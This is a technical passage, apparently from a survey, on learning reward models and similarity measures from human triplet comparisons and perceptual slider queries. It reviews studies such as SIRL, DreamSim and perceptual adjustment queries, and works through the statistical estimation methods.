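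Features learned from all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as those of an untrained network. With these features, reward models trained on 70 of a person's preference answers also predicted the other 30 better (p = 0.025). This held even when the features were learned without that person's similarity answers (p = 0.043), which suggests that one pool of similarity answers could serve people who never contributed to it.

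These gains were much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues ran three such tests, the third with simulated preferences, and neither p-value above would fall below 0.017, the threshold after a standard correction for three tests. SIRL also learned from 1,000 more human answers than the untrained network did, so the study doesn't show whether 100 more preference answers from each participant would have helped just as much.

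Participants found some of the similarity queries hard. Some judged the same movements differently depending on their viewing angle, and others struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Bobu and colleagues admit that by explaining the features they had almost "engineered" the participants' view of the task.

### Preference as closeness to an ideal

The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, assumes that each person has an ideal item and prefers whichever option is closer to it, so it needs no separate similarity answers. The ideal item need not exist. Someone whose ideal reply is 200 words long will prefer a 250-word reply to a 400-word one, and also to a 50-word one. A reward that only rises or only falls with length can't represent both preferences.

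Under this model, a person choosing between A and B is judging whether their ideal is more like A or more like B. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that a preference is then a triplet whose anchor is unknown. The STE formula applies unchanged, and a person's utility for an item is the negative of its squared distance from their ideal.

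If the learner knows how to measure distance, it can locate the ideal as it would place a new item on a map. If it knows the ideal, it can learn a Mahalanobis distance from the answers as it would from any triplets. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, showed how to learn both at once. Their example is a shopper who prefers one material for $50 shoes and another for $200 shoes. Ordinary Euclidean distance can't represent this preference because it treats each feature separately.

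The difficulty is that the unknown matrix M and the unknown ideal, z, are multiplied together. But when the learner subtracts one squared distance from the other, the term that contains z twice cancels:

d_M(A,z)² - d_M(B,z)² = AᵀMA - BᵀMB - 2zᵀM(A - B)

A and B here are the two items' lists of feature values. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, replace -2Mz with a single unknown list, v, which turns the right-hand side into

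AᵀMA - BᵀMB + vᵀ(A - B)

This is a weighted sum of the unknown entries of M and v, and the learner can calculate all the weights from the features. It can therefore fit M and v together without getting stuck in a suboptimal local minimum of the loss, then work out z from them.

For example, a reply can be described by its length in hundreds of words and its number of examples. Reply A is (3, 1) and reply B is (2, 2). Suppose M gives length a weight of 1 and examples a weight of 4, and the person's ideal is (2, 1). The squared distance from the ideal is 1 for A and 4 for B, so the person prefers A. In the rewritten formula, v is (-4, -8), and the difference between the squared distances is 13 - 20 + 4 = -3, which matches 1 - 4. Dividing each entry of v by minus twice the matching weight in M gives back the ideal, (2, 1).

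Xu and Davenport tried the method on PhD admissions at Georgia Tech, taking comparisons from past decisions. They counted every applicant with a fellowship as preferred to every other applicant, and every admitted applicant as preferred to every rejected one. A sample of 100 applicants gave 3,333 comparisons. The ideal applicant the method learned had a grade average of 4.06, above the scale's maximum of 4.0, and a quantitative test score of 162.5 out of 170.

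The admissions committee probably did not think a perfect test score was worse than 162.5. Xu and Davenport explain that the committee considered factors missing from the data, so some rejected applicants had higher scores than some who won fellowships. An ideal in the middle of a scale can therefore indicate a missing feature rather than a real preference for the middle.

### What each person has to answer

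With 10 features, one person's answers must determine 65 numbers, 55 for M and 10 for the ideal. Canal and colleagues reduce the number of answers each person must give by assuming that everyone shares the same sense of distance and differs only in their ideal. With K people and d features, each person then gives an average of at least d + d(d + 1)/(2K) answers, which is about 10.6 for 100 people and 10 features. The comparisons must also cover at least 66 different items.

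These counts assume that each answer gives the exact difference between the two squared distances, but a real answer gives only the sign of that difference, and the sign is sometimes wrong. Canal and colleagues proved that the number of such answers needed per person still grows roughly as d + d²/K.

Wang and colleagues proved that if each person gives d or fewer answers, the learner generally can't learn anything about the shared distance, even from infinitely many people. This is because each person adds d unknowns, the entries of v, and for any M the learner can choose those entries to fit d answers perfectly.

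This is a serious obstacle for text, because a language model's internal description of a reply often has more than a thousand dimensions, so each person would have to answer more than a thousand queries. Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer answers per person when the items fall into groups, each of which varies in only a few ways. The learner works out the distance within each group from a few answers per person, then combines the results. Wang and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data.

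Similarity triplets avoid the problem because people compare items with a visible anchor instead of an unknown ideal. Developers can therefore learn a shared distance from many people who each answer one question. But preferences are easier to collect, and Wang and colleagues note that developers can infer them from what people do, such as which items they engage with.

### Triplets that tune or test AI models

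Some researchers use similarity answers, without asking about preferences, to make an AI model's similarity measurements closer to people's judgments. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) did this for images. The researchers used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each from a single prompt, so that the three images showed the same kind of thing but differed in pose, colour or layout. Online workers chose which of two images was more like the third. Over ten rounds, the researchers dropped any triplet that got a dissenting vote and kept the 20,019 with at least six unanimous votes.

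The researchers then combined three existing vision models and adjusted less than 1% of the models' parameters, using a loss much like SIRL's. Agreement with people on held-out triplets rose from 90.8% to 96.2%. But the researchers had discarded about 80% of their triplets to keep only those on which everyone agreed, so these figures don't show how well the tuned model does when people disagree.

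Tuning also reduced agreement on another dataset, THINGS, whose triplets show objects from different categories. Fu and colleagues conclude that people making quick judgments go by appearance rather than category. So a model tuned on one kind of similarity can get worse at another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 study of vision models, therefore tests broad and fine similarity separately.

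In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead tuned vision models on people's sense of categories. They started from THINGS, in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out, the same question used in SIRL. To get more data than people could supply, they adjusted one vision model to imitate the human answers and used it to label new triplets of photographs. They then tuned other models on those labels.

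The test used new answers from 473 people. On triplets that mixed broadly different categories, the models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time before tuning and 66% to 69% afterwards. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. Before tuning, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Tuning also helped the models recognise a category from one labelled example in 32 of 40 tests.

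*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations* reports that tuning on the DreamSim triplets made vision models better at many tasks but worse at some natural-image tasks they had previously done well on.

Triplets can also test a model without changing it. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 language models 35,000 triplets about 128 everyday objects, such as "lion" and "banjo". They fitted a map to each model's answers and compared it with a map built from 4.7 million human answers. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match.

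Part of that effect may come from the test, because the models had to reply with only the name of an item, and instruction tuning teaches them to follow such directions. Some of the open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, although they scored much lower on a standard reasoning benchmark. A model could match human similarity judgements about animals and objects perfectly and still write replies that people don't want.

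### When likeness and value depend on different features

SIRL's simulated annotators judged similarity and value by the same four features, so the simulations can't show what happens when people judge the two by different features. The study with real people had a similar setup, because participants learned about both relevant features before answering any questions.

If people notice a feature but don't value it, it does little harm, because a reward model can learn from some extra answers to give a feature like the mug's colour a weight near zero. Much more harm is done when people value a feature but overlook it. Suppose two replies to a medical question read almost identically, but one gives the wrong dose. Annotators who overlook the dose will pick these two as the most similar pair, and training will pull their representations together. If the two representations become identical,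 any reward model that uses only those representations must score the replies equally, no matter how many preference answers it gets.

One possible remedy is to let the preference answers adjust the features too. Bobu and colleagues tried this in simulation and found that SIRL worked better with its features frozen. But similarity and value depended on the same features in that simulation, so there was no missing feature for the preference answers to restore.

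A colour experiment that Canal and colleagues reanalysed in *One for All* provides evidence that similarity and value can differ. Forty-eight people stated their preferences between all pairs of 37 colours. The researchers described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow, in a space designed so that equal distances look equally different. If people valued colours according to the differences they see, ordinary distance in that space should have predicted their choices well. A learned Mahalanobis distance was markedly more accurate than ordinary distance, and it depended mostly on lightness.

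The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked these 48 people about similarity and the colour space is only a substitute for their answers. It does suggest that it is sensible to use similarity to find the features and preferences to set their weights. Here the three features were adequate, and only the weights had to change. The weights may also differ between people. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, one distance for everyone predicted choices slightly better than a separate distance for each person, but with many more comparisons the separate distances did better.

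Bobu and colleagues argue for asking about similarity because preferences for one task can hide features that matter in another. If someone wants the robot arm high above the table because of smoke, their preference answers contain nothing about the laptop, but their similarity answers can reflect both the arm's height and the laptop. This advantage is greatest when many people or tasks share the same features, and it depends on annotators noticing the features that matter.

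## Adjustment queries: moving a slider until the item changes

In an adjustment query, the annotator changes an item continuously until it meets a stated condition, and the program records where the annotator stopped. This measures the size of a difference, whereas a similarity triplet shows only which of two differences is larger. Xu and colleagues brought adjustment queries to machine learning as the perceptual adjustment query (PAQ), in which the annotator moves a slider and compares the changing item with a fixed reference.

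In one example for preferences, a bus ride costs $2 and takes 40 minutes, while a taxi ride takes 10 minutes. The annotator moves a slider that raises the taxi fare from $0 and stops when the two rides are equally attractive. Suppose this happens at $17. The taxi then costs $15 more and saves 30 minutes, so if utility falls linearly with cost and time, this person values a minute at 50 cents. A pairwise comparison between the bus and a $25 taxi would show only whether this person values a minute at more or less than about 77 cents.

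In Xu and colleagues' example for similarity, a slider gradually turns an apple into a pear, and the annotator stops where the fruit no longer looks like the apple. They suggest measuring colour blindness the same way, with a square that fades from red to green, and testing an image generator by asking people to mark the first picture in a series where a dog's breed clearly changes.

In a PAQ, the annotator makes an ordinal judgment, such as "more attractive than the bus" or "still like the apple", and the slider's position turns it into a cardinal answer. With the sliders on survey forms, people give a number without having anything to compare. Psychologists use a similar technique called the method of adjustment, in which a participant adjusts one image or sound until it seems to match another. Researchers treat any remaining difference as a measure of how perception distorts them (Mao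 and Stocker, 2024, *Matching identical stimuli with the method of adjustment produces counter-intuitive biases*).

### From a stopping place to an equation

Xu and colleagues give a full mathematical model only for the similarity form. It assumes that people judge differences by a Mahalanobis distance, and it uses Σ for the matrix of weights called M in the discussion of triplets. The reference item is a list of feature values, x. The slider moves away from x in a straight line, in a direction a, so at slider position g the annotator sees the item x + g·a. This item differs from the reference by g·a, and the squared distance between them is g² aᵀΣa. The reference has dropped out of the formula. If an item begins to look different when its squared distance reaches a threshold y, an annotator who never errs stops where

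g² aᵀΣa = y

Suppose items have two features, Σ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and y is 1. A slider that changes only the first feature has a = (1, 0), so aᵀΣa is 4 and the annotator stops at 0.5. A slider that changes only the second feature gives 0.25, and the annotator stops at 2. These two stops give the two diagonal entries. A third slider, which changes both features at the same rate, determines the remaining unknown, the off-diagonal entry s12. It has a = (1, 1), so aᵀΣa is 4.25 + 2·s12. The annotator stops at 0.485 if s12 is 0, as it is here, but would stop at 0.436 if s12 were 0.5.

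Three triplets determine much less. Let B differ from the anchor by 1 in the first feature, and let C differ by 1, then 3, then 5 in the second. The squared distance to B is 4, and the squared distances to C are 0.25, 2.25 and 6.25, so the annotator picks C as closer the first two times and B the third. The learner can infer that the first weight is between 9 and 25 times the second, where the true ratio is 16. These answers don't constrain s12.

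Multiplying Σ and y by the same number changes none of the stops, so Xu and colleagues let the researcher set y to any positive value. This doesn't affect predictions of which items one person finds alike, but it matters for comparing people. Someone who stops at 0.25 and 1, instead of 0.5 and 2, may notice smaller differences or may just need less change before calling an item "different", and we can't tell which from the stops. Xu and colleagues expect the reference item to reduce the miscalibration that affects ratings. In the apple form it can remove only some of that miscalibration, because everyone starts from the same apple but each person decides how much change is enough. The taxi form avoids this problem, since "equally attractive" needs no threshold.

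Real annotators don't stop in exactly the right place, so Xu and colleagues replace y with y + η, where η is random noise that averages zero:

g² aᵀΣa = y + η

If η varies between -0.2 and 0.2 in the example above, the stops fall between 0.45 and 0.55 for the first feature and between 1.79 and 2.19 for the second. The stops spread out more where the item changes slowly, which is plausible because a gradual transition is harder to locate than an abrupt one. Estimating Σ from noisy stops requires a special method because the noise is mixed into the measured position.

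### Six hundred answers against a thousand

Xu and colleagues compared the slider with ordinal queries in a simulation. The items had 50 features, and the true matrix had rank 10, so only ten combinations of features affected perceived similarity. They measured error as the size of the difference between the estimated and true matrices, divided by the size of the true matrix. The learner needed about 600 slider answers to reduce this error to 0.2, but at least 1,000 answers with each type of ordinal query they tried: similarity triplets, rankings of several items by closeness to a reference, and yes-or-no questions about whether two items are alike.

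The simulated annotators never made mistakes, which favours the slider. A matrix of this size and rank has 455 independent numbers to learn. Each perfect slider answer gives an exact equation about them, as in the two-feature example. A perfect triplet answer gives at most one bit, so 1,000 triplets supply at most 2.2 bits per number. Real annotators' slider answers give a range instead of an exact equation, which removes some of the slider's advantage.

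The ordinal queries also suffered from random selection. For the yes-or-no question, Xu and colleagues drew both items at random and set the threshold at a squared distance of 10. The average squared distance between two random items in their setup is about 5.7, so roughly 92% of the answers must have been "alike", and each answer carried only about 0.4 bits on average. Choosing pairs near the threshold would have made each answer more informative. The slider has the advantage that the annotator finds the threshold without any help from the program, but the simulation still compares it with unselected ordinal queries, not with the best available.

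Even if we take the result at face value, the slider saves time only if each answer takes not much longer than an ordinal answer. If the best ordinal query needs 1,000 answers and the slider needs 600, a slider answer must take less than about 1.7 times as long.

*Learning the eye of the beholder* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) partly answers the objection about noise. In simulations of colour perception, they added three different levels of noise to the slider answers and kept the ordinal answers perfect. They report that the slider still achieved the lowest error per answer. However, their colours varied in two dimensions instead of 50, so the learner had only three numbers to find for each reference colour. They also drew the noise from the formula their method assumes, so the simulation can't show how much accuracy would suffer if people's errors lean in one direction.

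### Four people and eighty colours

Chen and colleagues also tried the slider on four people, three with normal colour vision and one who was colour-blind. About 8% of men and 0.5% of women are colour-blind, and the usual tests sort them into a few types. Chen and colleagues wanted to describe each person's colour vision individually.

The study had 80 questions, covering 20 directions of change from each of four reference colours. The slider ran the opposite way from the apple example, so the participant started at a colour unlike the reference, moved towards it, and stopped at the first colour that looked similar. The stops around one reference mark the boundary of the region in which the person can't tell colours apart. In the model, this region is an ellipse. With the matrix from the two-feature example, it would extend 0.5 in one direction and 2 in the other.

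The long axis of the ellipse points in the direction in which the person distinguishes colours worst. According to theories of colour blindness, the long axes for different reference colours, when extended, meet at one point, whose position depends on which kind of colour receptor in the eye is missing. Chen and colleagues assumed that people with normal colour vision also have such a point, and wrote a program to estimate where each person's axes meet.

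The fitted ellipses varied from person to person, even among the three participants with normal vision, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their method captures individual differences. Twenty stops are plenty to fit an ellipse, which needs only three numbers once its centre is known. But Chen and colleagues do not report asking anyone the same question twice, so part of the variation could be inconsistency in how people used the slider. The study is evidence that people can answer PAQs about colour and that the answers produce plausible ellipses. The participants answered no other type of query, so the evidence that the slider beats triplets comes entirely from simulation.

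The colour study also raises a problem for the original model. Chen and colleagues gave every reference colour its own matrix, because colour scientists have known since the 1940s that the ellipses change across the colour chart. Xu and colleagues use a single matrix for all items. Their formula does not depend on the reference, so they suggest collecting repeated answers by keeping the direction fixed and changing the reference item. If sensitivity depends on the reference, this would average answers about different ellipses. One compromise is to let sensitivity change gradually. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, which measures the smallest colour changes people can detect, offers a method for doing this in any domain where the internal noise that limits people's performance varies smoothly from one item to the next.

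### How easy the question is

Xu and colleagues call the PAQ "cognitively lightweight". Like other comparisons, it requires no scoring, and they argue that the slider also provides context. An annotator who sees a red apple and a yellow apple may not know whether to judge colour or kind. Once the slider shows the apple turning into a pear, the annotator knows that kind matters. This context could also settle whether the red car is more similar to the red apple or the blue car.

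The argument is reasonable, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how long their query takes or how tiring people find it, and Xu and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. A slider query may also take more effort, because one answer can contain several ordinal judgments. The annotator has to check whether the item is still the same at several positions, and may move back and forth before settling.

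How many comparisons a slider answer replaces depends on how precisely people stop. Suppose a slider sets a taxi fare from $0 to $60, every fare is equally likely to be the matching one, and the annotator usually stops within $3.75 of it. The answer narrows the $60 range to one $7.50 wide, an eighth as large, which is worth about 3 bits. Three pairwise comparisons could do the same if the program halved the range each time and the annotator never erred, so the slider is the better query only if it takes less time than three comparisons. Pairwise comparisons are hardest near the matching fare, which favors the slider, but the last part of the slider adjustment is hard too.

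Careless answers can also distort the result more than in triplets, where the worst a careless person can do is pick the wrong one of two answers. A careless stop can be wrong by any amount, and early stops distort the result more than late ones because the equation squares the position. In the two-feature example, the correct stop for the first feature is 0.5, which gives a weight of 4. Stopping at 0.25 gives a weight of 16, and stopping at 0.75 gives 1.8.

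Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value, makes people more likely to stop early. The fare in Xu and colleagues' example starts at $0, so anchoring would make people appear to value their time too little. Mao and Stocker provide evidence of another bias. Ten participants adjusted one patch of tilted texture until its angle matched that of another patch. When the two patches had the same amount of visual noise, any distortion in how people see angles should have affected both equally and cancelled out, but participants still consistently set angles too far from the horizontal and vertical. When one patch was noisier, changing which patch participants adjusted should have reversed the error, but it did not.

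Mao and Stocker conclude that people's matches don't depend on perception alone. This is a serious problem for the noise model, which assumes that errors average zero whatever the direction of change. Asking more people or repeating the question reduces random error, but not errors that always lean the same way. Their task used angles, and the size of such errors for apples or taxi fares is an open question.

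Several design changes could help. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026), a study of how people read charts, used a slider with no starting position. The handle appeared only where the participant first clicked, and participants could then drag it or move it with the arrow keys. Chen and colleagues placed the reference at a random point on each slider, so that nobody could do well by always stopping at the same place.

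Another remedy is to run each slider in both directions. Suppose the item begins to look different at a distance of 2 from the reference, and the annotator always stops the slider 0.3 too late. The annotator stops at 2.3 when the slider moves away from the reference, as with the apple, and at 1.7 when it moves towards the reference, as with Chen and colleagues' colours. The average is 2, which is correct. Using both directions doubles the number of questions and removes only errors that depend on the direction of movement.

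*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) points out that a slider left at the centre can mean that a person likes two options equally or can't compare them. A separate "can't say" button would distinguish these cases.

### Items that change without a break

A PAQ needs a continuous series of items between the reference and something clearly different. Image generators can supply one because they produce a picture from a list of numbers that a program can change gradually. When items are described by measurable features, such as a taxi fare or the size and price of a house, the program can change those features directly.

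Generated series do not always change smoothly. In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) studied sliders that apply an edit to a photograph at increasing strength. They found that existing sliders have dead zones, where the picture barely changes; jumps, where it changes abruptly; and reversals, where moving the slider forward partly undoes the edit.

In a PAQ, an annotator whose threshold lies in a dead zone could stop anywhere within it. At a jump, people with quite different thresholds would all stop at the same place, so the data would not show the difference. After a reversal the item may look like the reference again, so the slider has more than one correct stop. Xu and colleagues' equation covers none of these cases, because in it distance from the reference always grows in proportion to slider position.

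Serrano-Lozano and colleagues reduce these faults by training a small addition to an image editor, so that the perceived change grows evenly with the slider. Their program then spaces the slider positions separately for each picture. Spacing can hide dead zones and jumps but can't repair a reversal, so the training has to remove reversals first. In a test on 300 edits, their method scored 0.016 on one of two measures of reversals, where lower is better, while six other methods scored between 0.078 and 0.488. It came second on the other measure.

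Using this slider to learn about similarity would be partly circular, because it measures perceived change with DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues tuned on similarity triplets. Equal steps of the slider would therefore look equal, on average, to the people who answered those triplets. To learn how one person's perception differs, a researcher would need to record the underlying strength of the edit as well as the slider's position.

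Some edits, such as removing an object, have no halfway point, so Serrano-Lozano and colleagues left them out of their test. Most changes to text have the same problem. A program can gradually change a number in a reply, such as a price or a dose, and can change the reply's length almost continuously. But a reply that cites a real study can't turn by small steps into one that cites an invented study. For language models, this limits adjustment queries to a few measurable properties and excludes many of the qualities for which developers collect pairwise comparisons.

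### Matching and choosing can disagree

The taxi question is an example of matching, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as another. Psychologists have found that matching and choosing often give different results. If people had fixed trade-offs, the results would be the same, and a person who stopped at $17 would take the taxi at $16 and the bus at $18.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012), established the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In a study of the *prominence effect in healthcare priority setting*, 1,348 participants acted as policymakers and adjusted medical treatments until a treatment with a lower health risk and one with a lower cost seemed equally good. When they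 later chose between such pairs, the general public chose the option with the lower health risk 92% of the time and experts chose it 84% of the time, although equally good options should have been chosen about equally often.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the difference to the purpose of the task. People who have to choose, as in a pairwise comparison, look for something that separates the options, and the most important attribute is a natural candidate. People who have to make two options equal, as with the taxi slider, look for a balance.

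People also give an attribute more weight when they answer in its own units, according to Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). In one experiment, participants considered two bets, an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose, 71% took the likelier win, but 67% set a higher minimum selling price for the $40 bet. Tversky's explanation is that participants focused more on the dollar prizes when they answered in dollars. These reversals fell by nearly half when the prizes were things such as a week of free cinema or a dinner for two. The same pattern appeared without any risk, when participants compared a smaller sum paid soon with a larger sum paid years later.

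Researchers disagree about the explanation. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments on bets, and their data did not fit the 1988 theory. But they found that people ranked the bets differently when they rated how attractive the bets were than when they gave buying prices, so the dispute is only about why the method of answering matters.

For the taxi slider, Tversky's result suggests that people answering in dollars will give the fare too much weight and stop too low. For someone who cares most about time, the prominence effect also lowers the answer. This person might stop at $17 but might well take a $20 taxi when offered a choice, while a reward model trained on the slider answer would recommend the bus. For someone who cares most about money, the two effects work in opposite directions, and the size of the net error is hard to predict.

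Training a reward model on a mixture of answer types could therefore combine trade-offs that don't agree. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* gives some indication of which types agree. People's judgments of how strongly they preferred one option, like their choices, favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute. Matching and money values favoured it less, and ratings fell in between.

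In Tversky's view, people often have no fixed preference before someone asks, and partly construct one while answering. If so, neither the slider nor the choice reveals a true fare. Researchers can still check whether the two methods agree by offering each matched pair to the annotators as a choice. If many people choose between the bus and a taxi at the fare they set, about half should take each. Researchers can also have the slider change the taxi's travel time instead of its fare. If the annotator who set the fare at $17 now adjusts the travel time of a $17 taxi, a consistent answer would be 10 minutes. A much shorter time would mean that the annotator's trade-off between time and money depends on which one the slider changes.

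## Estimating a similarity measure from slider positions

Three slider stops are enough to work out the matrix Σ by hand when there are two features and the annotator makes no errors. With 50 features, Σ has 1,275 distinct entries, and every real stop is slightly off, so a program has to find the matrix that best fits many inexact answers. Xu and colleagues showed that the standard method for this gives wrong results on slider answers, and designed a different one.

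### The answer inside the measuring matrix

The quantity aᵀΣa is a weighted sum of the entries of Σ. The weights are the products of the entries of a, and they form a matrix of their own, a aᵀ. Multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, written with angle brackets, so aᵀΣa = ⟨a aᵀ, Σ⟩. The equation for a slider answer, g² aᵀΣa = y + η, then becomes

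⟨A, Σ⟩ = y + η, where A = g² a aᵀ

In the two-feature example, with weights of 4 and 0.25, the slider in direction (1, 1) stops at 0.485. All four entries of A are 0.485², or 0.235. The inner product is 0.235 × (4 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) = 1, which is y.

Trace regression is the task of estimating a matrix from its inner products with other matrices. Normally the researcher chooses each of those other matrices, A, and the answer is the inner product, y. For example, if an annotator rated how different two fixed items looked, the items would determine A and the rating would be y. With a slider, the researcher fixes y in advance, and the annotator's answer, g, determines the size of A. Xu and colleagues call this an inverted measurement.

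### Where ordinary least squares goes wrong

Least squares finds the matrix S that minimizes the average squared difference between ⟨A, S⟩ and y. It works when the noise is unrelated to A. But an annotator who stops the slider late makes A larger, so here the noise is part of A.

If a single feature has a weight of 4, y is 1, and η is 0.2 half the time and -0.2 the other half, then the squared stop, g², is 0.3 or 0.2. Late stops give larger values of g², which have more influence on the fit, so least squares estimates the weight as 3.85 instead of 4. Collecting more answers would not correct this error.

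Features that the annotator ignores cause a separate problem. Suppose items have 50 features, but only two combinations of them affect perceived similarity, so that Σ has rank 2. Xu and colleagues choose directions at random, drawing the change in each feature from a normal distribution. Some of these directions change almost nothing that the annotator notices. Along these directions, the annotator moves the slider a long way before stopping, so g² = (y + η)/(aᵀΣa) becomes very large.

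If the two combinations count equally, aᵀΣa is less than a tenth of its average in about one direction in ten. With ten equally important combinations, this happens in about one direction in 5,800. A distribution that produces such extreme values too often is called heavy-tailed. Because a least-squares fit squares the measurements, a few extreme ones can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

### Repeats, truncation and a penalty

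Xu and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The researcher decides on the total number of answers, N, and the number of repeats for each direction, m. This leaves n = N/m different directions. With 6,000 answers and two repeats, there are 3,000 directions.
2. The program draws the n directions at random.
3. Annotators answer m slider queries for each direction.
4. The program averages the m squared stops. If one answer has noise variance ν², the average has variance ν²/m, so late stops distort the fit less.
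5. The program replaces any average above a threshold, τ, with τ itself.
6. It multiplies each result by a aᵀ to get the measuring matrix for that direction, then finds the positive semidefinite matrix S that minimises the average of (y - ⟨A, S⟩)² plus λ times the sum of the eigenvalues of S.

Each eigenvalue is the weight on one combination of features. Penalizing the sum of the eigenvalues pushes the small ones to zero, which favors low-rank matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every local minimum of this problem is also a global minimum, and standard software can solve it.

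Xu and colleagues adapted truncation, which cuts off extreme values at a threshold, from *A Shrinkage Principle for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Fan, Wang and Zhu, 2016). When the extreme values came from noise in the answers, Fan, Wang and Zhu truncated only the answers, not the measuring matrices. With a slider, the answer is part of the matrix, so Xu and colleagues have to truncate it there. Truncation introduces a small, consistent error, since it treats the annotator as having noticed a change sooner than they did, but it protects against rare large errors. The end of a real slider has a similar effect if annotators who see no change leave the handle there.

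The recommended values of m and τ depend on the noise variance, the rank of Σ and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, none of which a researcher would know in advance. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues took the general form of each setting from the theory and tuned the constants by cross-validation.

### How fast the error falls

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this method's error that holds with high probability. For d features and N answers, the limit is proportional to (d/N)^(1/2) when noise is low and (d/N)^(1/3) when noise is high. Halving it therefore takes four times as many answers with low noise and eight times as many with high noise. In both cases, doubling the number of features requires doubling the number of answers to keep the same limit. Consistent with the theory, the simulated error curves for different numbers of features lined up when plotted against N/d.

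The low-noise rate is the usual one for estimating low-rank matrices. The high-noise rate is slower because some of the answers are used to repeat directions. Eight times as many answers allow four times as many directions, with each repeated twice as many times.

Whether noise counts as high depends on the number of answers as well as on the annotators. The high-noise rate applies when ν² divided by the square of the largest possible y + η exceeds √(d/N). With 50 features, y set to 1 and noise spread evenly between -0.2 and 0.2, this requires about 580,000 answers. With noise spread evenly between -1 and 1, it requires about 7,200, but the annotators would have to be very erratic, stopping anywhere from zero to 41% beyond the correct place. With fewer answers, the formula for m gives 1. These figures are rough because the theory does not specify constant factors, but they suggest that many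 studies would not need repeats.

The limit also grows with the rank r in proportion to r^(3/2), instead of the usual r^(1/2). When more combinations of features matter, the item changes faster along a typical slider, so people stop sooner and the measurements shrink while the noise stays the same size.

### Eight combinations of features or fewer

The proof requires Σ to have rank above 8 because it needs the fourth power of g² to have a finite average, so that extreme stops are rare enough for truncation to control. Since g² contains 1/(aᵀΣa), this depends on how often aᵀΣa comes close to zero. For random directions a drawn from a normal distribution, the average of 1/(aᵀΣa)^q is finite only if the rank is more than 2q, which is 8 for the fourth power.

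The limit also appeared in simulations with 50 features. Above rank 8, higher ranks required more answers for the same accuracy. At ranks of 8 and below, the error still fell with more answers, but much more slowly.

This restriction is awkward because people may well judge similarity by only a few features. In Bobu and colleagues' study of robot movements, only two features mattered. The restriction matters less when every feature affects people's judgments, as in the two-feature example. People then stop proportionally sooner when a direction is longer, and the entries of A can't grow without limit. In that example, none can exceed 4 if the annotator makes no errors. The extreme values arise when only a few of many features matter, which is the case the penalty is designed for.

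### A bias in scale only

Xu and colleagues show that the noise biases least squares, and they use repeats to reduce the bias. Three lines of algebra, which are not in their paper, show that the biased answer is wrong only in scale. Let E be the average over directions and noise, and assume, as they do, that the noise averages zero and is independent of the direction. Without truncation or a penalty, and with unlimited answers, least squares finds the matrix S that satisfies the first line. The second line substitutes S = cΣ, for which ⟨A, S⟩ = c(y + η), and the third solves for c.

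E[(y - ⟨A, S⟩) A] = 0

E[(y - c(y + η))(y + η)] · E[a aᵀ/(aᵀΣa)] = 0

y² - c(y² + ν²) = 0, so c = y²/(y² + ν²)

So least squares returns cΣ, which shrinks every entry of Σ by the same factor. In the single-feature example, ν² is 0.04 and c is 0.96, so the estimated weight is 3.85 instead of 4.

Scale doesn't affect which of two items is more like a third, because multiplying both squared distances by c keeps their order. It does affect whether two items count as alike, because that depends on a threshold. The researcher can correct for this by replacing the threshold y with the average squared distance at which annotators stopped, which is cy under the fitted matrix. Dividing that average by y gives c, and dividing the fitted matrix by c recovers Σ.

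In their simulations of noisy answers, Xu and colleagues report an error measure that includes errors in overall scale. Their test of the best number of repeats used noise as large as y, for which c is 0.75. Plain least squares would therefore have an error of at least 25%, even with unlimited answers and every ratio between entries correct. Four repeats would reduce that minimum to about 8%.

If scale doesn't matter, the paper's proof gives a better result than the one it states. Measuring error against cΣ instead of Σ cancels the noise bias, which is the only part of the error that repeats reduce. The rest shrinks as (d/N)^(1/2) without repeats, at any noise level. A researcher who wants only relative similarity should therefore use each answer on a new direction, as long as the assumptions about noise hold.

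The ratios between the fitted weights may be wrong if people are less consistent about some features than others, because each direction then has its own shrinkage. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 when the slider changes the first feature in the two-feature example and 0.36 when it changes the second. The fitted weights are then 3.85 and 0.18, and their ratio is 21 instead of 16. Repeating queries would reduce this distortion, but rescaling the weights would not remove it.

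Xu and colleagues suggest getting repeated answers by changing the reference item or by asking different people. *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady, 2026) tested sliders that turned a neutral face happy or sad in 100 steps. Among its 124 participants, the stopping distance varied considerably between people and between reference faces. When people's matrices differ, averaging their answers doesn't give the average of their matrices. If one person gives a feature a weight of 4 and another gives it 1, their squared stopping distances are 0.25 and 1. The average, 0.625, corresponds to a weight of 1.6, but the average weight is 2.5.

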